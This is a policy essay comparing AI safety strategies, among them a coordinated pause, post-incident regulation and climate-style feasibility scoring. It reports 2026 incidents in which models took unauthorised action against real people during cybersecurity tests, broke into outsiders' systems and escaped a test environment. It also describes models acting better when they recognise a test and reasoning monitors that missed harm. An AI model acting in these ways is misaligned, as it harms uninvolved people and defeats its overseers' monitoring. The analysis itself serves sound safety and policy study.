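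A commenter there pointed out that using the existing powers would damage the government politically and that it might lose in court. This is a good reply to the team, because a power that officials rarely dare to use is less dangerous than one that hundreds of inspectors exercise every day. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would help citizens notice abuse, but they would still need courts or elections to stop it.

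Anyone who makes this objection should also ask who would hold power without the plan. Krier argues that moving power from companies to the state does not solve the problem of concentrated power. AI 2040 Plan A warns that a race would end with a chief executive or a president in sole command of superintelligence, which no constitution was written to restrain. Both sides fear concentrated power but disagree about which course leads to it. Lifland roughly estimates that, among futures without an AI takeover, 58% are great under Plan A (42 out of 72) and 40% under Plan D (10 out of 25). By his estimates the plan helps, but many futures in which people stay in control still fall short, and concentrated power is one possible reason. Naam and Krier gave no comparable estimates for the course they prefer.

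### Naive compared with what

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noticed that people who call Plan A naive about human cooperation don't think it naive to expect superintelligence to go well by default. They also don't seem to worry that superintelligence might itself concentrate power. He thinks this position makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030. In that case, he wrote, Plan A is "naive, but every other option is naive squared".

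Buterin's remark covers two faults, since a plan can be naive about whether anyone will adopt it or about whether it will work. By the estimates in AI 2040 Plan A, Plan A is weak on adoption, while Plan D is the most likely to happen but fails to prevent a takeover three times out of four. Calling all the plans naive does not rank them, but it removes the assumption that the familiar course is the realistic one.

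The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok comes closest to the uneven standard that Buterin describes. He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. He also noted that alignment has improved along with capability, and he expects this to continue because customers want reliable products. Yet he would not accept large sacrifices of property rights without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He requires a clear solution before slowing AI development but not before continuing it. His evidence of progress is real, but the market rewards companies for fixing faults that customers notice, and a system that hides its intentions would seem reliable to them.

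Larsen answered that Tabarrok had misread the plan, which continues development to top-expert AI before pausing. Tabarrok replied that its first principle is "Buy Time". His reply has some merit, because the scenario stops new training for most of 2029, and a period that would last one year in a race lasts about six. But he was objecting to a pause at 2023 capability levels, and AI 2040 Plan A also holds that stopping at a low level of capability would slow safety research.

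Mowshowitz's charge that critics imagine a race in which nothing goes wrong is less fair to Naam. Naam considers the danger of superintelligence but calls it a made-up threat, arguing that steep diminishing returns make a runaway improvement in AI software improbable. Given that forecast, he is right to compare Plan A with fairly ordinary technological progress. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence should oppose the plan, so his real disagreement with Naam is about the forecast.

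For people who are unsure, as Buterin is, a simple inequality shows how much the forecast matters. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence arrives soon if nobody slows AI down, *b* the harm that Plan A prevents if it does, and *c* the harm that the plan causes if it does not. An agreement is then worth having when

s × b > (1 − s) × c, or s > c / (b + c).

Lifland's figures imply that Plan A cuts the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points compared with Plan D. If its restrictions would otherwise do as much harm as a 5-point risk of takeover, the agreement is worthwhile once *s* exceeds about 10%. If they would do as much harm as a 20-point risk, *s* must exceed 30%. Someone who thinks the plan would reduce the risk by only 5 points needs *s* to be above 50% even with the lower cost. (Buterin would have both camps name in advance the events that would show who was right.)

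One Plan A author thinks that nearly every disagreement with Krier stems from whether superintelligence is real. Krier rejects this and says his doubts are about whether superintelligence must arrive as a single agent with its own drives. The team answers that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Another commenter believed firmly in superintelligence and still distrusted the proposals. Friedman's case barely depends on whether superintelligence is real, because two governments could agree about the danger and still fail to agree on terms. Expectations about AI explain much of the dispute over whether Plan A is desirable, but much less of the dispute over whether anyone could carry it out.

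### Whether ten more years would solve alignment

Nate Soares of MIRI expects superintelligence and wants governments to act, but doubts that Plan A would work. He objects to the stage after 2035, when AIs as capable as top experts do most of the alignment research.

AI 2040 Plan A does not assume that these AIs will be trustworthy at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people constantly test the defences. Researchers use whatever useful work they can get from untrusted AIs to make more trustworthy ones, and only then delegate most of the research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. A billion well-aligned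 AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, might finish in a few years.

Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. The correct answer may be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he thinks people who had come that far would probably continue anyway. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the task may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Kokotajlo adds that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, in which case years of good behaviour in a guarded data centre would be weaker evidence of alignment than they seemed.

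Soares prefers Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". He expects leaders to ignore a warning in 2037 but hopes they will agree to a worldwide halt. This may look inconsistent, but the two decisions differ. A halt would require governments to give up something they do not have yet, while Plan A would require them to keep resisting a final step that their own AIs could take within months. On the other hand, by 2037 they would have years of practice at inspecting one another, and published research would let outsiders see the warning too. Soares also thinks that attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. If governments never attempt it, campaigners for a halt will have to persuade them with whatever goes wrong during the race.

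## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

A government that adopts none of these plans can still respond after an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does, but people rarely ask for a plan for that response. Responding after an incident requires no action today, so it looks like the baseline rather than a strategy, and its supporters seldom publish details that critics could challenge, such as a timetable or a list of inspectors' powers.

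There is a serious case for making rules in response to incidents. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators then changed the rules. Such rules also address a fault that exists, whereas rules based on a forecast may guard against the wrong danger. But a plane crash is hard to overlook, and the investigators and the rest of the fleet survive it, which may not be true of an AI failure.

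With AI, somebody must notice the incident, understand why it happened and trace it to a particular system. The damage must be small enough to recover from, and somebody with enough power must act before a worse incident occurs. Suppose each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. All five are then met 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. The 80% is invented, but the example shows that a strategy with no glaring weakness can still fail about two times out of three.

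### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that run much of America's critical infrastructure so they could repair their own software first. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Glasswing grew from 20 organisations to 150. Nobody had been hurt, and the developer had noticed and announced the danger itself, so the first steps were about as easy as they could be.

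| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | 0 |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department expands voluntary testing of unreleased models | 28 |
| 21 May | President Trump postpones signing an order on AI security | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 63 |
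| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them | 66 |
| About 1 August | Officials finish the testing framework that the order called for | 116 |

The restriction gave defenders nine weeks before Anthropic released models of the same class. R&D World reports that in the first month Mozilla used the model to help fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number an earlier Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because a fix protects users only once they install it. They are still the best evidence from 2026 that a quick response can reduce a specific danger.

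The White House also moved quickly for an administration that had favoured leaving AI companies alone. In early May the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were working almost full time on a system for handling such models (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Under the order that followed, companies can let the government examine a model for 30 days before releasing it (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*). Officials had 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

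Companies can decline to take part. According to a clause quoted by California Insider, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory. Officials met their deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about seven weeks earlier, so the framework came too late for the first models of the kind that had prompted it. Anthropic had added safeguards and said it had worked with the government on Mythos, so the release was not careless.

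### The July test at the UK AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took sustained, unauthorised action against a real open-source software project and people connected with it. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the behaviour began |
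|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The behaviour begins | 0 |
| 28 July | AISI notices it and stops the tests | 3 |
| 4 August | AISI publishes an account | 10 |
| 1 October | AISI announces new controls and resumes most testing | 68 |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate investigations | 90 |

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. But its *Incident Report* admits that general security monitoring detected it, because the institute had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

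Other incidents took much longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while assembling records for an independent review by METR, it found a fourth case that the search had missed, from about seven months earlier, in January. A later search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

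Understanding what had happened was even harder. Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. Developers can fix a misconfigured test by correcting its setup, but if a model finds excuses to continue, they need to change its training or keep it away from such tasks. A government that had acted on the first explanation might have required better test equipment without addressing the models' biased reasoning.

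In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation from the UK test and added evidence that the model was dealing with real, uninvolved people. Mythos 5 carried on, even in cases where it correctly said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm them. Five other recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI often showed the same inconsistency. These findings took almost three months to publish, so anyone planning to respond to an incident within weeks should expect to act before knowing its cause.

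Investigators also had a large advantage in the UK case because AISI had run the test itself and held complete records. In other cases, the victim might see only a stranger behaving oddly online and be unable to tell which model was responsible, or whether it was a model at all. The AI researcher David Krueger raised a related problem about another incident that month, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Krueger asked whether OpenAI could establish from its logs that no model had copied itself out, whether anything could have tampered with those logs, and whether the findings were reliable when the company relied heavily on AI to investigate. He wanted OpenAI to demonstrate its conclusion with very high confidence.

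Perhaps no set of logs could meet that standard of proof. Krueger sets it because an escaped model might make a later pause impossible, since nobody could stop the model without finding every copy. Such an escape could do little visible damage at first and still not be survivable. AISI wrote that even in the UK test, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

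### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard at AISI. After its own incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed and set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

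Anthropic then recreated one of its incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This improvement may be partly illusory, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suspect that some newer models avoid harmful actions because they recognise that their alignment is being tested. Anthropic also found that monitors reading a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed its most serious incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

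Nobody had thought to test for this combination of faults before it appeared, but developers now do. Post-incident response works well for this kind of repair. The organisations involved could make these changes without a new law or agreement from competitors.

The British government itself did less. In September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said in October that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It had little power to impose any, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. By mid-November it still had no legal power even to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out.

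### Who must report an incident and who can order a halt

Laws that require companies to report incidents can make the first steps depend less on goodwill. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours but, as signed, applies only from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The state laws may not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June.

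California's law might not have covered the July test. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and on models that deceive their own developers to get around controls. The July test injured nobody, the model tried to mislead outsiders, and AISI is a government body, not a developer. The law therefore leaves out some of the near misses that would be most useful to learn from. AISI published its account anyway, seven days after discovering the problem, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

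Requiring companies to report is also much weaker than having the power to stop them. The two state laws rely on fines. The AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could end the model's sale in Europe, but it would not stop a training run in the United States.

The closest thing to a government-ordered halt in 2026 was a US Commerce Department order to Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department told it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view.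 It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports.

The halt was temporary, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. But ten days before the halt, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licensing. A prediction in early June that this administration would never block an American company's model would have been wrong within two weeks. The episode is weak evidence that officials could stop development, because it restricted who could use two finished models, and Anthropic could presumably have kept training others.

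The order's legality is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it. A company facing such an order cannot easily tell what it must fix to get its models back. Critics of Plan A worried about officials having too much power over AI, and an unpublished order based on a disputed reading of the law gives them as much reason to worry as Plan A does.

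### Crises and prepared ideas

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". On this view, a crisis can suddenly make a politically impossible policy possible, as with the pandemic measures Mowshowitz cited in defence of Plan A. Mowshowitz also gives the more recent example of the American government's response to Mythos, which he says would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

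The dates from 2026 support both halves of Friedman's claim. The quickest government action, the June directive, came three days after the models' release and relied on an existing law. The Commerce Department took four weeks to expand an existing testing programme. Officials took until about August to produce a new framework, even though it was voluntary. The pandemic followed a similar pattern. Governments could close schools within days because they already had the power and needed no new technology, while vaccines took most of a year, even with earlier research and enormous political will behind them.

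Stopping dangerous training runs in several countries would, like making a vaccine, require preparation that closing a school does not. A crisis can quickly raise P(the actor tries), but it raises P(it works | the actor tries) much less unless somebody has already prepared the chip registers, tests and legal powers. Someone who relies on post-incident response therefore has a strong reason to fund that preparation now, before an incident occurs.

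A suitable crisis also may not come first, and many incidents change nothing. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. AISI urged caution in interpreting its findings because it had switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove. This caveat was honest, but it gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the warning a reason to do so.

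Let *w* be the chance that any given serious incident is a warning shot, and let *x* be the chance that it is too large to recover from. The rest change nothing. If these chances stay constant and incidents are independent, the chance that a warning shot comes before a disaster is

w / (w + x).

If 5% of incidents are warning shots and 1% are disasters, a warning shot comes first about 83% of the time. If the two are equally common, it comes first half the time. These rates probably won't stay constant, because more capable systems can do more damage, and people who have seen many minor incidents may find the next one less alarming. Better safeguards could make a warning more likely to come first. Somebody also has to act on the warning, so the chance that the strategy works is lower than the chance that a warning comes first.

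### Agreeing in advance what would justify a slowdown

Vitalik Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI should agree now on which events would trigger a slowdown. Such an agreement can appeal to both sides because they disagree. Someone who thinks a trigger has a 2% chance of occurring, and that the slowdown would lose them 100 points, expects to lose only two points by agreeing. Someone who thinks the trigger is likely gains a commitment they could not get by arguing about the forecast. Both sides also decide what evidence would justify a slowdown before anyone knows which company that evidence will embarrass.

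Mowshowitz replied that AI had already passed earlier red lines and nobody had acted. The companies' record supports this, since they later weakened or dropped several of their own stopping thresholds. A threshold is easy to accept while it is far away, but as it gets closer, people find reasons why the situation is not quite the one they had in mind. If everyone had agreed in 2025 to slow down once an AI agent took sustained action against real people without instructions, then after July 2026 one side would have said that this had happened, and the other would have replied that it happened in a test, with the safeguards off, and that the model may have thought the people were imaginary.

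An effective trigger needs a measurement, an independent judge and a consequence that takes effect unless somebody votes to stop it. Trump's June order partly provides the first two, but its only consequence is an invitation to share the model with the government. The invitation may still produce useful information, but it cannot slow a company that declines.

A red line with an automatic consequence requires someone who can impose it on unwilling companies, including those in other countries if they are close behind. People who call a pause infeasible cite these same requirements. So Mowshowitz's objection applies to a future pause as well as to Buterin's triggers, and a supporter of either has to explain why governments would keep to it after ignoring earlier warnings.

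### Whether responding later means pausing later

Most responses in 2026 required no general pause. Mozilla repaired its browser, AISI changed its tests and Anthropic changed its training. If future incidents also involve faults that developers can find and fix without pausing development, post-incident response can work.

An incident might instead show that developers do not know how to make the next generation of models safe. With no specific fault to repair, governments that wanted to avoid a worse incident would have to stop or slow development until researchers found an answer. Responding after an incident would then amount to a pause that starts later. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own cases. It called alignment "unsettled science" and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of development.

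It is inconsistent to reject a pause because rivals would cheat and inspectors could not catch them, and then to rely on stopping after a serious warning, since the warning would not give inspectors better tools. Someone can consistently hold that a pause is infeasible now for lack of political will and that a crisis would create that will. But they then have to explain how everything else a pause requires, such as monitoring, would be ready in time. If monitoring equipment takes one to two years to build, as Plan A estimates, and work on it starts only after a warning that comes six months before a disaster, the equipment would not be ready in time even if all governments agreed to stop.

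Supporters of an early pause also rely on future incidents more than they tend to admit. Plan A's deal follows several frightening incidents, and campaigners who cannot win a vote today often expect to win it after the next accident. Like everyone else, they need incidents to happen in a favorable order, which is a matter of luck.

AISI's pause of about nine weeks shows how such a stop can work on a small scale. AISI could keep to it because the tests were its own and it did not have to worry that a rival would get ahead during those weeks.

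## How climate research came to test every pathway for feasibility

Climate researchers have argued for years over plans that leave the hardest part for later. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to hold global warming below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. To study how the world could do this, researchers use integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, land use, the economy and the climate together. The researcher sets a limit on warming, and the model calculates the cheapest set of measures that keeps warming within that limit. The result is a pathway, a timetable of emissions and technologies for the rest of the century.

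By 2016 nearly all the pathways that met the Paris goals depended on carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Very little of the technology they needed existed.

### What the models assumed

Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people emit, so a temperature limit implies a rough budget for emissions. Anderson and Peters (2016) put the budget for a likely chance of staying below 2°C at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes. At the 2016 rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would use it up in 15 to 30 years. Removing a tonne from the atmosphere later lets people emit an extra tonne now and still meet the budget. In many pathways the planned removal was about as large as the remaining budget, so it roughly doubled what people could emit.

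Most of the carbon removal in these pathways was to come from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops, which absorb carbon dioxide, and power stations burn them, capture the gas and bury it. The pathways typically needed one to two times the area of India for these crops, and many assumed large-scale use of BECCS as early as 2030. In 2016 there was one large demonstration plant. After two decades of research and pilot plants, researchers had struggled to show that carbon capture was viable even at power stations burning fossil fuels, which are more uniform than crops.

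BECCS dominated the results because of how the models handled time and risk. They often assumed perfect knowledge of future technologies and gave less weight to later costs. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a cost of *C* dollars in *t* years counts today as

C / (1 + r)^t.

Suppose that removing a tonne will cost $200 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that counts as $17 today, so the software prefers it to a cut that costs $50 now. If the modeller allowed for only a one-in-four chance that removal would work, the expected price would be about $70 for each tonne removed, and the cut would be cheaper. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the damage if removal failed.)

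Modellers also usually published net emissions, with carbon removal already subtracted, which hid how much removal a pathway included. Anderson and Peters thought that many policymakers, and even many academics, did not realise how large the amount was.

Anderson and Peters objected that the pathways treated carbon removal, an unproven technology, as technically, economically and socially viable, while governments avoided fast emissions cuts because they were politically and economically difficult. Yet fast cuts could begin with existing measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. They also compared the possible outcomes of relying on removal. If governments cut emissions less and removal works as modelled, warming will probably exceed the Paris goals slightly and temporarily. If removal fails, the world could be heading for about 4°C of warming. Anderson and Peters called removal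 "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and wanted governments to keep researching it but to plan their cuts as though it would not work at scale.

Critics replied that this would sideline useful technology. Geoengineering Monitor's *The promise of negative emissions* reports that they compared carbon removal to a life preserver, which may not save the person in the water but is better than nothing. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because a device not yet developed might save them. Both analogies have a point. Someone already in danger needs whatever help there is, but a government deciding how much to emit can still avoid the danger.

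Anderson and Peters judged carbon removal more strictly than their own alternative, rapid emissions cuts. They wrote of "huge opportunities" for such cuts at little to modest cost, but the pledges governments had just brought to Paris implied rising emissions until at least 2030. If the cuts were that cheap, something other than cost was stopping governments from making them. The world also can't easily do without removal. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, reported in 2022 that reaching net zero emissions required some removal in every available study.

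Modellers responded by building pathways that relied less on carbon removal. A prominent one from 2018 limits warming to 1.5°C with no removal beyond new forests, by assuming that the most efficient ways of using energy spread rapidly around the world. Critics questioned that assumption, because people tend to spend some of what they save through efficiency on using more energy. The doubtful assumption was now about energy demand instead of supply, so researchers needed a way to test every part of a pathway.

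### Five dimensions and one example

Elina Brutschin and colleagues proposed such a test in 2021, and the IPCC applied it in its 2022 report on cutting emissions. It scores each pathway, decade by decade, on about two dozen indicators in five dimensions. The geophysical dimension covers whether there is enough sun, wind and plant material. The technological dimension covers how fast new equipment must spread, and the economic dimension covers costs such as lost growth and early closures of power stations. The socio-cultural dimension covers changes in how people live, such as using less energy or eating less meat. The institutional dimension covers whether governments can cut emissions as fast as the pathway requires.

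Each indicator gets a rating of low, medium or high concern. According to the Austrian research institute IIASA, low concern means the literature documents such a change, medium concern means one could plausibly extrapolate to it from current knowledge, and high concern means it is "unprecedented and speculative".

Brutschin and colleagues based the thresholds on past rates of change where they could. Wind power raises medium concern if its share of electricity grows by more than 10 percentage points in a decade, and high concern if it grows by more than 20. For BECCS the thresholds are only 2 and 5 points, because it is a new technology that needs large, complex plants, which tend to spread more slowly than small, mass-produced units. For economic losses, they used government spending during the COVID-19 pandemic as the comparison. For institutions, they looked at how well countries that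 had achieved large emissions cuts were governed.

The table shows scores for an invented pathway over one decade, with one indicator from each dimension and low, medium and high concern counted as 1, 2 and 3.

| Dimension | Indicator | Medium concern | High concern | Pathway | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Energy from biomass, in exajoules | over 300 | over 600 | 200 | 1 |
| Economic | Share of coal power retired early | over 20% | over 50% | 30% | 2 |
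| Technological | Growth in BECCS's share of electricity | over 2 points | over 5 points | 6 points | 3 |
| Socio-cultural | Fall in energy demand | over 10% | over 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Institutional | Cut in emissions per person, given the quality of government | depends on both | over 20% with a governance score below 0.6 | 30%, with a score of 0.5 | 3 |

The framework combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Here that gives

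(1 × 2 × 3 × 1 × 3)^(1/5) = 18^(1/5) ≈ 1.8.

Suppose the modeller drops bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and assumes a 25% fall in energy demand instead. The technological score falls to 1, the socio-cultural score rises to 3, and the total is still 1.8. Because the assessment covers both, a modeller can no longer make a pathway look easy by shifting the difficulty from technology to social change.

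Brutschin and colleagues applied the full version to several real pathways. The 2018 low-demand pathway was very disruptive before 2030 and fairly easy afterwards. A pathway with energy-intensive lifestyles needed major disruption in the middle of the century and again near the end, mostly because it relied on carbon removal.

### Where the main obstacles were

The greatest concern was institutional capacity, because many pathways required rapid emissions cuts in regions whose governments had limited ability to deliver them, including much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Hardly any pathways reached physical limits, and most of the required growth in technology looked manageable. Concern about lifestyle change also scored low, but this is less reassuring because few pathways relied on such changes and many models provided little data on them.

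Pathways that began global cuts immediately were more disruptive at first, but those that waited ten years scored as more difficult overall. The IPCC got similar results from a newer and larger collection of pathways. Institutional concerns were the most important, and most concerns arose before mid-century. The main exception was the physical strain of carbon removal, which came later. The share of pathways with a given feature isn't a probability, because eight modelling teams produced 90% of the IPCC's collection.

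Political scientists approach the problem by starting with the people who have to act. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp argue that much discussion mistakes desirability for feasibility by stressing the benefits of action and how to motivate people. They ask how much money the particular actors who must take each step would have to spend, how many votes they would lose, and whether they could bear those losses.

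The best example is an alliance of countries, cities and states that pledged to phase out coal power. Most members had power stations more than 35 years old and got less than 20% of their electricity from coal. Their pledges would prevent less than 1% of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. China had almost half of the world's coal power and got about 70% of its electricity from coal, and its plants were 12 years old on average. The number of signatories was therefore weak evidence that the rest of the world could follow.

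Low capacity makes success less likely but does not rule it out. Most countries that introduced nuclear power had economies of over $50 billion, but Pakistan, spurred by India's nuclear weapons programme, built a plant with an economy of $13 billion. Jewell and Cherp think such cases are rare.

Later work put these limits inside the models. For *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024), Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues ran eight models with caps on each region's carbon price and yearly emission cuts, based on how effective its government was. Without feasibility limits, the most ambitious pathways had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. With them, the best chance fell to between 5% and 45%, mainly because of the institutional caps. If governments never became more effective than they were in 2020, and technology and energy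 demand also developed unfavourably, even the chance of staying below 2°C was only 30–50%.

Bertram and colleagues also note that prominent earlier research concluded the whole world had to start cutting emissions together from 2010 to stay below 2°C. That did not happen, but clean energy improved so much faster than expected that the goal was still achievable in Bertram and colleagues' models.

### Objections to the test

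The most obvious objection to judging feasibility by precedent is that the past may be a poor guide to what people can do, especially in a crisis. France, for example, replaced most of its oil-fired electricity within about a decade of the 1973 oil shock, largely by building nuclear plants. Jewell and Cherp (2023) review both sides in *The feasibility of climate action*. Optimists expect stronger policies and falling costs to speed up change. But both also shaped past transitions, as did the vested interests that resisted them, so anyone who expects faster change this time should explain why the balance of these forces will be different.

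Studies can allow for crises by labeling them. A study of hydrogen in Europe separated technologies that spread in an emergency from those that spread in ordinary conditions. Another study, of fossil fuel decline, excluded cases caused by war or economic collapse, since neither is part of any climate plan.

Setting the thresholds also takes judgement. Pandemic spending is a debatable guide to how much growth voters would give up for the climate. The thresholds for falling energy demand come from the research behind the low-demand pathway, not from history, so they are a weak check on that pathway. Users can change the thresholds in an online tool, and stricter ones raise the level of concern but do not change the general pattern. The framework also deliberately omits ecological damage, which its designers treat as a matter of desirability rather than feasibility. This omission is especially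 important for CO2 removal, because Deprez, in *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal*, puts the sustainable limits on land-based removal well below the technical potential in the IPCC's report.

Combining the scores can hide a fatal problem, because a pathway that cannot work without a particular step may fail on that step alone. Four scores of 1 and one of 3 have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a geometric mean of only 1.25. The United Nations' Human Development Index, where high scores are good, uses a geometric mean so that good scores cannot easily make up for a bad one. When high scores are bad, the same formula has the opposite effect and gives the worst score less influence.

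The institutional measure produced the main finding, but it is the crudest of the measures. It gives all the governments in a region a single score for how well they can carry out a policy, and it leaves out whether they want to. The United States, for example, would score well but could still refuse to act.

Jewell and Cherp doubt that any general list of indicators can cover every obstacle, or that experts can score very different options consistently. They prefer to start by setting aside a plan's details and looking at how similar efforts turned out, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, and then adjust for what is unusual about the plan. In one Australian scenario, for example, wind and solar power replace coal, which declines about as fast as it did in Britain during two separate decades and as oil did in France. But Britain's decline stalled between those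 decades, its second phase came while electricity demand was shrinking, and France relied on nuclear power. The Australian scenario includes neither shrinking demand nor nuclear power, so the precedents make it credible but don't show that it would work.

### What carries over to AI

Several AI plans rely on automated alignment research much as the climate pathways rely on carbon removal. Developers can continue now because a future technology is supposed to deal with the consequences. Some treaty plans similarly rely on political will that is supposed to appear once leaders understand the danger. The climate framework's most useful feature is that it requires every plan to state such assumptions and checks them all against the same list. Scoring by period is also worth copying because it would show whether a plan reduces the difficulty or only postpones it, though for AI the periods would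 have to be months or a few years.

The numerical thresholds from climate research do not carry over to AI. Nobody has aligned a system much smarter than people, and no group of countries has capped the training of AI models, so there are no past rates for either. Most complete AI strategies would be rated "unprecedented and speculative". That would not help to rank them, but it would show that an adviser is wrong to apply the description only to the treaty.

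Some parts of the strategies have a track record, such as the American chip controls and the companies' promises. The rest could be judged as Jewell and Cherp suggest, by accepting looser comparisons when close ones are scarce and being open about the differences. The hydrogen study used precedents as distant as nuclear weapons and smartphones. Arms inspections could similarly inform estimates for an AI treaty, although AI models, unlike missiles, become easier to build every year. A precedent for alignment is harder to find, because engineers in other fields rarely test something that might behave well only because it recognises the test.

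Climate researchers also have a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they can add up emissions from any source and check each year whether the total is falling. No such unit exists for comparing a year's delay in AI development with a better method of detecting deception, so any comparison has to rely on rough estimates of how much each reduces the chance of disaster.

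## A method for comparing strategies fairly, with a worked example

Some researchers have already made rough estimates of this kind, and others have asked the same questions about rival strategies without giving numbers. Each attempt does a different part of the comparison well, so all are worth borrowing from.

### Earlier attempts at an even comparison

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considered what the best plan would be at different levels of political will. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75%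 under Plan E, but recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. The recommendation also depends on how likely each level of will is and on what people inside AI companies can influence.

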